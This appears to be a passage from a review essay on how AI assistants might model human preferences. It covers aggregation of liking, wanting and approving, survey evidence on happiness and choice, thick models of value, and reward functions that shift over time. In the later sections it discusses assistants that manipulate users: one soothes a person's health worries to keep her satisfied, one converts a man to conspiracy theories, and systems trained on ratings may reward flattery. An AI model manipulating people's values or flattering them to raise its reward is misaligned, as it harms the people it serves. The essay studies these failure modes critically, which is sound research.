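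Schoots and colleagues suggest starting with a list of states, such as possible arrangements of someone's living room. To measure liking, a camera would record the person's facial expressions in each state and a program would convert them to numbers. For wanting, the program would infer a reward function from the person's behaviour. For approving, the person would rate each state. The researchers would then rescale the three sets of numbers to make them comparable.

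The measure of wanting is the weakest of these. Bob's actions depend on what he approves of as well as what he feels drawn to. If he resists biscuits on most evenings, inverse reinforcement learning will give resisting a high reward, and a rule that combines this reward with his approval will count the approval twice.

Behaviour also doesn't determine the reward for each state, as the hiker's climb showed. This matters because one of the post's rules treats scores below −5 differently from higher scores.

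### Conditions on a rule

The post proposes three conditions that a good rule might meet.

- Unanimity: if one state scores higher than another on liking, wanting and approving, it must score higher overall.
- Veto: strong disapproval can rule a state out, whatever the other two scores are.
- Limited inequality: the three scores shouldn't be too far apart, so a state that does fairly well on all of them can beat one that does very well on two and badly on the third.

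These conditions come from economics, constitutional law and the theory of voting, where the problem is to combine the preferences of many people. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that use only people's rankings of three or more options and work for any set of rankings. He also required that a rule rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and that its comparison of two options depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that any such rule must always follow the strict preferences of one particular person.

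If we treat liking, wanting and approving as voters, Arrow's theorem also applies to Bob. A rule that used only the three rankings would have to always follow the same attitude or break one of Arrow's other conditions. Schoots and colleagues avoid this by using the size of the scores, but they then need a way to compare a point of liking with a point of approving.

### Bob's three evenings

Suppose Bob's possible evenings have these scores.

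| Evening | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sugar and ate it | 50 | 60 | −40 |
| Saw sugar and resisted | −10 | −20 | 40 |
| Never saw sugar | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The post considers four rules. The first uses only wanting, as a model of what people do, and the second uses only approving, as a model of what they should get. The third, with L, W and A for the three scores, measures how far each falls short of 100:

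R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)².

Squaring gives large shortfalls extra weight, which favours balanced states. Under the fourth rule, if the lowest of the three scores is below −5, the total is that score. Otherwise, the total is the approving score if that is below 0, and the average of all three if it is not.

| Rule | Ate | Resisted | Never saw | Best evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting alone | 60 | −20 | 0 | Ate |
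| Approving alone | −40 | 40 | 20 | Resisted |
| Squared distance | −23,700 | −30,100 | −26,400 | Ate |
| Thresholds | −40 | −20 | 6.7 | Never saw |

The assistant's decision therefore depends on the rule, even though everyone agrees on the scores. It also depends on the units. If we multiply all the approving scores by 1.5, the squared-distance totals become −29,700 for eating, −28,100 for resisting and −24,900 for never seeing sugar. Eating drops from first place to last, although Bob's attitudes haven't changed.

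Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this, because there are several reasonable ways to do it and they can produce different rankings. Stretching each set of scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 100 makes the squared-distance rule rank eating first. Multiplying each set so that its largest score, ignoring the sign, is 100 makes the same rule rank never seeing sugar first.

With the first method, the result can also depend on states unrelated to sugar. Suppose the list also includes a reunion with an old friend, which scores 200 for liking, 200 for wanting and 40 for approving. Bob's liking and wanting scores for biscuits are now small by comparison, and never seeing sugar now ranks above eating it. This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on the other options.

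A simple weighted sum would avoid some of these problems, but it cannot rank the sugar-free evening above both of the others unless a weight is negative. If Bob eats on one evening and resists on three, his scores average 5 for liking, 0 for wanting and 20 for approving, each at least as good as if he never saw sugar. Anyone who thinks the assistant should hide the biscuits must therefore use a more complicated rule or argue that the scores leave something out.

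### Problems with the threshold rule

The threshold rule gives what many people would consider the right answer for Bob, and according to the post it satisfies all three conditions. But it violates unanimity.

| State | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | −4 | 0.1 | −2.63 |
| Second | −4.5 | −4.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The second state is worse on all three scores but has a higher total. Because Bob slightly disapproves of it, the rule counts only that disapproval and not how unpleasant the state is. A simple fix is to add 3.33 to the average of every state that passes both thresholds. That average can't be lower than (−5 − 5 + 0) / 3, or −3.33, so the addition keeps these states above the ones that fail.

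The rule's treatment of unpleasant duties is harder to fix. Suppose Bob could visit a dying friend, which scores −60 for liking, −30 for wanting and 90 for approving, or stay at home and watch television, which scores 20, 30 and −50. The rule scores each option by its lowest number, so television wins by −50 to −60. The veto was supposed to protect what Bob approves of, but under this rule a low score for liking or wanting can also veto an option.

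The result can also depend on how finely the modeller divides time. Suppose the first half of an hour's run scores −30 for liking, −10 for wanting and 30 for approving, and the second half scores 40, 20 and 30. An agent that applies the threshold rule to each half and adds the results gives the run −30 + 30 = 0. Resting at home, which scores 5 on every attitude in each half, gets 10. But if the agent adds up each attitude over the whole hour before applying the rule, the run gets 26.7 and resting still gets 10. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, so the modeller has to choose the length of a step before the rule can give running a definite score.

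Schoots and colleagues point out the further problem that people seem to give more weight to liking when choosing for the near future and more to approving when choosing for later. For example, suppose a week's delay halves the weight of liking but reduces the weight of approving by only a tenth. If we leave wanting aside, a biscuit tonight is worth 50 − 40 = 10 to Bob, while a biscuit next week is worth 25 − 36 = −11. No single reward function can express this unless the state includes the date.

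### Whether the scales can be compared

Life satisfaction scores are hard to combine even though they use a single scale. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* notes that a step from 6 to 7 may not mean the same thing for two people, and that the scale has no natural unit for adding scores up. Liking itself may not fit on a single scale. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, studies typically find at least three components in people's reports of their well-being, although these share a common core. Income, for instance, predicts how satisfied people are with their lives but not how happy they feel.

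Bob could perhaps set the weights himself by telling the assistant how much enjoyment he would give up for an evening he can be proud of. But his answer will partly reflect wanting if he gives it with a packet of biscuits in front of him, and mostly reflect approving if he gives it after calm reflection. The post suggests asking people how they would like their attitudes to be combined. This amounts to using approving to set the weights, which may be right but gives approving more authority than liking and wanting before the score is calculated.

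### Complexity and concerns

One reader of the post worried that the aggregation rule would have to be very complicated and depend on things other than the three scores. For example, Bob might want his enjoyment of sugar to count for more on his birthday and for less after a warning from his doctor. With enough such exceptions, the rule would contain most of the information about Bob's values, and splitting his preferences into three types would simplify very little. The post partly accepts this, since it recommends choosing a rule case by case.

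The same reader asked what would happen if a machine learned only from what people approve of. It might neglect pleasure, or it might not, because people generally approve of enjoying themselves. If they do, their approval already partly reflects liking, and adding a separate score for liking counts it again.

Another reader argued that Bob's conflict is between two concerns, meaning things his preferences are about. He approves of resisting sugar because of his health, and he likes and wants it because of its sweetness. The assistant would then need a list of his concerns and a rule for which takes priority in each situation, instead of a formula for adding up types of preference. Never seeing sugar is as good for Bob's health as resisting it and spares him the effort, so the assistant has a reason to hide the biscuits that doesn't rely on an arbitrary threshold. Concerns should also carry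 over better to new situations, such as the introduction of the calorie-free sweetener.

However, the scores above suggest that health and sweetness aren't Bob's only concerns. He eats no sugar whether he resists it or never sees it, so if he cared only about health, he should approve of both equally. Instead, resisting sugar scores 40 and never seeing it scores 20. He may be proud of his self-control, in which case hiding the biscuits takes away a chance to use it. An assistant that considered only health and sweetness would miss this.

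Some conflicts don't seem to be about different concerns. In one of the post's examples, someone talking to a racist wants him to change his mind but also wants him to feel bad, and feeling bad makes him less likely to change it. The reader who proposed the idea of concerns wasn't sure how to apply it to this case.

A model could include both concerns and types of preference, because they explain different things. Bob's concern for health explains what he is after, and the fact that he approves of healthy food without wanting it explains why he may need help to eat it.

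### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happy

No experiment has measured all three attitudes in the way the post describes. The closest work is a set of surveys in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which asked 2,699 Americans about hypothetical decisions. In one, the options were a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep, and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six. People said which job they would choose, said which would make them happier or more satisfied, or answered both questions. Some also said which they would want themselves to choose.

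These questions only roughly match the three attitudes. Expected happiness is a prediction of liking, and what people want themselves to choose is close to what they approve of, but the surveys don't measure wanting in the narrow sense.

People who answered both main questions said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. In all seven decisions that involved money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. For example, among students who expected one of two jobs to make them happier, 23% thought they would be happier in the job that allowed more sleep but would choose the one that paid more, and only 1% said the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers conflicted.

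People may give different answers to two questions simply because someone asked them both. When a different group answered each question, the average gap between choice and expected happiness shrank by about a third. Only 7% of the students said that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them.

The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life, such as health and social status. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other 11 aspects alone for 21%, and all 12 together for 41%. After happiness, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status had the most weight. Happiness had nearly four times the weight of purpose, but this comparison assumes people use the rating scales for both in the same way. Aspects near the top of the list also tended to get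 more weight.

Happiness was a much worse guide to some important decisions. When students chose between following their passion and a more practical career, it accounted for only 24% of the variation in their choices, and the other aspects added 13 percentage points. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% would choose the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion.

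Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they would want themselves to choose, to check whether weak self-control explained the study's results. The answers differed from people's choices in 28% of cases. Weak self-control didn't seem to explain the results, because the main conclusions held when the researchers analysed these answers instead. People apparently also approve of giving up some happiness for other things.

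### Real choices and combined scores

Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so the same economists also studied a decision that shapes people's careers. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. A matching system uses these rankings to assign places and gives students little reason to misstate their preferences. The students rated their top four programmes on expected happiness, life satisfaction and nine features, such as prestige and location.

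Prestige mattered a lot for the students' choices but not at all for how happy they expected to be during training. If two programmes differed only by 20 points of prestige on a 100-point scale, the estimates imply that a student would choose the more prestigious one 62% of the time but expect to be happier there only 50% of the time. Social life, by contrast, influenced expected happiness about twice as much as it influenced choice.

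The economists also tried combining several well-being questions into one score, choosing the weights that best predicted the students' rankings. For each of the nine features, they compared its relative importance according to the score with that in the students' choices.

| Measure | Typical error in a feature's importance |
|---|---|
| Happiness during training | 99% |
| Life satisfaction during training | 73% |
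| Position between the worst and best possible life | 63% |
| Those three combined | 58% |
| Those three plus happiness in three later periods | 69% |

Combining questions helped little, if at all, even under these favourable conditions. But the well-being measures often matched the students' choices between two particular programmes, even though they gave the wrong trade-offs. A combined score for Bob could similarly predict his choices on most evenings and still give a wrong estimate of how much sugar he would give up for his health.

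None of these questions measured what the students approved of. A student who chose prestige over happiness may have thought prestige was worth the sacrifice, or may have wished she cared less about it.

### Weights on aspects of life

Later work drops the types of preference and estimates weights for things people might care about, which is closer to the idea of concerns. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) listed 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in two to six of them. One option might be slightly better for a person's health and the other much better for their freedom of choice.

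One approach is to assume that a small change in someone's well-being is roughly a weighted sum of the changes in different aspects of it. Happiness and life satisfaction had large weights, but so did health, security, freedom, morality and the well-being of one's family.

The weights hold only near a person's current situation. Someone like the nurse, once she is down to three free evenings, won't sell another at any price. Benjamin and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the weights regularly, as statisticians do with prices. They also warn about double counting. If a list includes both health and life satisfaction, and people are more satisfied when they are healthy, the total counts some of the benefit of health twice.

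These weights may also reflect what people approve of more than what they want. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that abstract questions may lead people to state the preferences they would like to have. Social status ranked very low in this survey, but prestige strongly influenced where medical students chose to train. This is what we would expect if people care about status more than they approve of caring about it, although the two groups were different and prestige may partly reflect good teaching.

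Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected far more data of this kind, with over a million stated choices about 126 aspects from 3,358 people, or about 300 choices per person. Participants also rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, and the researchers estimated how much one more point of each was worth.

### The missing study

Schoots and colleagues called for a small questionnaire study as the next step, but nobody appears to have done one. Researchers would measure the three attitudes, combine them into one score, let a learning agent maximise that score, and check whether people were happy with what the agent did.

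Part of the work wouldn't require new participants, because Benjamin and colleagues' replication data for the 2012 surveys are public. Researchers could use the data to test how well a combination of expected happiness and what people want themselves to choose predicts what they say they would choose. This would help describe people's choices, but it wouldn't show which rule an assistant should follow.

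To find that out, researchers could follow volunteers for a month of ordinary evenings. The volunteers would rate how much they approved of each activity beforehand and how much they enjoyed it during it, and the researchers would measure wanting by how much effort the volunteers made to start. A few weeks later, the volunteers would say which of two past evenings they would rather an assistant had arranged for them. The post suggests satisfaction in hindsight as such a standard, although memory has its own biases, as the cold-water experiment showed.

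The researchers could fit each aggregation rule to half of these judgements and test it on the other half. They should also test approving alone, since the judgements in hindsight are a form of approval. If no combination predicted the second half better than approving alone, measuring people's faces and effort would have added nothing the assistant could use.

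## Reasons, norms and changing values

The aggregation rules treat liking, wanting and approving differently, but each produces a single score for an assistant to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject maximising such a score as the aim for any assistant that serves someone throughout their life. They call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist" and break it into four theses.

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility or reward function.
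2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. Aligning an AI system with one person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Aligning it with many people means having it satisfy their combined preferences.

Someone can accept some of these assumptions and reject others, but most alignment methods rely on at least two. Incomplete preferences and goals that depend on history already count against the first two. The fourth concerns groups, so the third matters most for the assistant that shops for Bob. A main objection to the third is that a preference doesn't show why the person has it.

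### The same choice for different reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that preferences inferred from choices mix values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and fads. For example, someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to other people's expectations.

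Suppose Lena and Priya, who work for the same accounting firm, regularly cancel dinner with friends to work late. Lena stays because the work absorbs her, while Priya stays because her colleagues look down on anyone who leaves at six. An observer who saw only these choices, even for a year, would infer that both prefer work to dinner. Then the firm closes its office and everyone works from home, where nobody can see when anyone stops. Lena keeps working late, but Priya starts joining her friends for dinner.

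The observer's model would predict Lena's evenings after the move but not Priya's. Before the move, it could also have misled an assistant that managed their calendars into declining invitations for both women, although Priya might have preferred help leaving on time.

Economists and philosophers have tried to fix the problems with preferences by setting aside choices made under conditions such as addiction, correcting for biases, or asking people which preferences they want to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that each fix depends on a judgement about what distorts a choice, which the preferences themselves don't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem when inferring rewards from behaviour. Priya's choices alone don't show whether her colleagues' disapproval distorts them. It may not, since many people sincerely care about being respected at work.

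A researcher needs some theory of what values are even to ask useful questions about them. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher has to know which choices would reveal it, such as one between telling the truth and being kind.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which represent what a person attends to when choosing, why it matters to them, and in which contexts. The name comes from philosophy, where thick concepts such as "honest" and "healthy" both describe and evaluate, while thin ones such as "good" only evaluate.

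A thick model could record that a woman wants to be healthy so she can be there for her children. It would then predict that she'd turn down a training plan that took her away from them every weekend. Her past choices between salads and burgers wouldn't reveal this.

Such a model also needs a way to tell values from other motives, and the paper suggests several. Besides leaving out merely instrumental criteria, a modeller could accept only values that people have relied on in real situations, or ask whether a value improves on an earlier one. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which would explain when each should come first.

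On this view, writing values down as ordinary text isn't enough. For example, if a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

People's own words are ambiguous in the same way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave, in the survey that accompanies the PRISM conversations. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. But some people who asked for truth wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular views included. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. People also attached conditions, such as no abusive language unless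 the user asks for it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and not what people would say after reflection. The conditions are also less of a problem than the conclusion suggests, because a reward function can score the same joke differently depending on whether the user asked for it. The different meanings of "truthful" are harder to handle. A program that pools everyone who wants truth will combine people who disagree about what makes an answer true.

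### A graph of values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make the most detailed attempt to collect thick values. They represent each value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, and leave out criteria that are merely instrumental. For example, a woman choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend might consider whether it is open, which is a practical matter, and whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects something she values.

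Their experiment involved 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation.

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what an answer should take into account. If they replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It then summarised what they attended to on a "values card", which they could edit.
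3. Participants read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The new value was supposed to clarify what mattered about the old one or balance it with something else.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. People who first answered that the girl should follow the Bible often turned out to care about things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience.

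About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position after they saw it next to two neighbouring values. This is a strong result on the endorsement test, but the researchers didn't check whether a card could predict its author's later choices. The interviews were also about how a chatbot should answer a stranger, and people may value different things in their own lives.

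The evidence that the values extend to new situations is weaker. When participants saw cards from all three questions, they judged 38.2% of the cards written for their own question wise to apply, and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. But the program had picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, so the cards were likely to seem relevant. The result could also mean that the cards were too general to give much guidance on any of the questions.

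The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. Counting votes leaves A and D tied with one each, but PageRank puts D first because D was judged wiser than a value that already had support. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. They suggest that the graph can bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts. However, this is one value on one question, and it came from about 13 of 60 conversations.

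A bigger concern is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. The team could measure this effect by writing stories for each change in both directions and counting how many people approve of both. They also hadn't tested the method outside the United States or trained a model on the graph. A year later, *Full-Stack Alignment* still described thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

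### When an assistant can change what someone wants

People's values can also change while an assistant is helping them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences shift as they learn, adapt to what is available, or deliberately cultivate a taste. If someone has only learned more, an assistant can serve the preferences she would have if fully informed. That doesn't help when neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed, or when the assistant caused the change.

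*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In a more troubling version, the assistant aims to maximise her satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

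They analyse such cases by writing the reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and the same event can earn a different reward under a different θ. Adding up the rewards therefore requires choosing which θ to use for each step.

Suppose a website can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he gives seeing them a reward of −100, but the first round turns him into a believer, who gives it +100. Showing him nothing has a reward of 0. If his state of mind at the time determines each reward, three rounds earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the website should convert him. If his original state of mind determines all three, they earn −300, so the website should leave him alone. But if he had been a believer from the start, under the second rule the website should keep him one even if he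 later began to have doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each.

| What the assistant maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward at each moment, as the person judges it then | It changes people so that they are easier to please |
| Total reward, as the person judges it at the end | It can manipulate people freely, because their earlier objections don't count |
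| Total reward, as the person judged it at the start | It locks in old values, or makes people miserable for the sake of them |
| Reward as the person would have judged it without the assistant | It can't help people's values improve beyond their natural course, and may still influence them badly |
| Reward at each moment, but without altering how the person's values develop | It gives up good influence too, and may do almost nothing |
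| Reward for the next step only | It can still mislead people, as clickbait does, and it plans poorly |
| Reward according to one "correct" reward function | Someone has to choose that function, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Improvements that every version of the person accepts | It may find none, and so do nothing |

The third rule can change people even though it ignores any change in their values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

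These examples are simple, and they assume that the assistant knows exactly how its actions change people. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The assistant already knows every reward, so more knowledge wouldn't remove the difficulty. Some existing systems follow rules similar to the first two. Recommendation systems often maximise engagement as it happens, and people who help train chatbots usually judge an answer after reading it, which may reward flattery.

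In the website example, a reward of −100 followed by rewards of +100 could equally describe someone who dreads joining a choir and then comes to love singing. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Adding θ to the state doesn't settle whether the influence is desirable, because someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

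Knowing why a person changed her mind can help in choosing between her old and new requests. If Alice dropped her diet because her doctor said she no longer needed it, her new request should probably take priority. If she dropped it because the assistant had talked her out of her worries, her new request should count for less. A record of her reasons could separate these cases, but not reliably, because in the second case Alice might sincerely say that she has become wiser and learned not to worry so much.

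Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that assistants follow norms suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected, instead of simply satisfying preferences. A norm against manipulation would forbid the assistant to soothe Alice's worries for the sake of a higher score, regardless of which version of her would be more satisfied. People seem to want something like this. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, 18% objected unprompted to AI that was biased or tried to influence users. But such a norm only limits what the assistant may do. The assistant would still need to work out what Alice values and which of her two requests to follow.

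### How far scores can go

A defender of scores can point out that the example of Lena and Priya is consistent with utility functions and shows only that "working late" is too crude a description of an outcome. Suppose dinner with friends is worth 3 to both women, and the value of working late is the sum of how interesting each woman finds the work and how much she values her colleagues' respect.

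| | Interest | Respect | Working late at the office | Working late at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Priya | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

At the office, working late scores 5 for both women, so both skip dinner. At home nobody sees them, so respect no longer adds to the score and only Lena keeps working. The scores now reflect the women's reasons and predict their choices.

Whenever a person's reasons produce a complete and transitive ranking, a modeller can assign numbers to it. Even the critics' own models work this way. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then act on the resulting ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues turn their graph into a ranking and suggest using it to train a reward model.

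Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that values are more complicated than the columns of a table. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do. This makes a score harder to calculate, but not impossible. Their stronger objection is that people can't always weigh their values against each other, so a score may impose a ranking on someone who has none, such as the woman choosing between law and music.

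They also concede that any model of preferences has to balance detail against ease of use, since a list of comparisons between every possible history of the world would be enormous and give little help with a new choice. And they accept scores for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries. They would presumably let Bob's assistant weigh price against quality, but not decide whether he should be on a diet.

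Richer models are also hard to test, because someone has to decide which reasons a person acted on. Smart and colleagues reviewed papers on AI alignment and classed 66% of the papers' accounts of values as thin and 3% as thick. But their annotators agreed only 53% of the time, so neither figure is reliable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person independently code a tenth of the survey answers. The two coders agreed moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

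Priya's motives would probably be harder to classify than a published paper or a written answer. Asking her might not reveal them, since participants in Hall's experiment argued fluently for moral views they had never held. A modeller who can always find another reason after the fact can explain anything Priya does, as can one who uses a utility function over whole histories.

Smart and colleagues also criticise the field for relying on an economic picture of people, and report that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable. They are right that researchers should justify this assumption. But researchers can find out whether a model of a value is wrong only if they can measure some part of that value.

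The defence shows that a score can represent any consistent set of reasons, but a modeller still has to find the right score. Either woman's numbers, Lena's or Priya's, would fit both women's evenings at the office. A modeller would need to know something about their reasons to include respect in the score before the move to working from home showed that it mattered.

Researchers could test how much knowing people's reasons improves predictions by interviewing people like Lena and Priya before their circumstances change. One group of forecasters would see only each person's past choices, and another would also see the interviews. If the second group's predictions were no better, thick models would be much less appealing as a way to extend values to new situations.

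Better predictions still wouldn't settle how an assistant should treat Priya's wish for respect. The table gives it a 4 because that is how strongly it affects her choices, but she may wish it didn't affect them at all. An assistant could help her keep her colleagues' respect or help her care less about it, and the table doesn't show which she would want.
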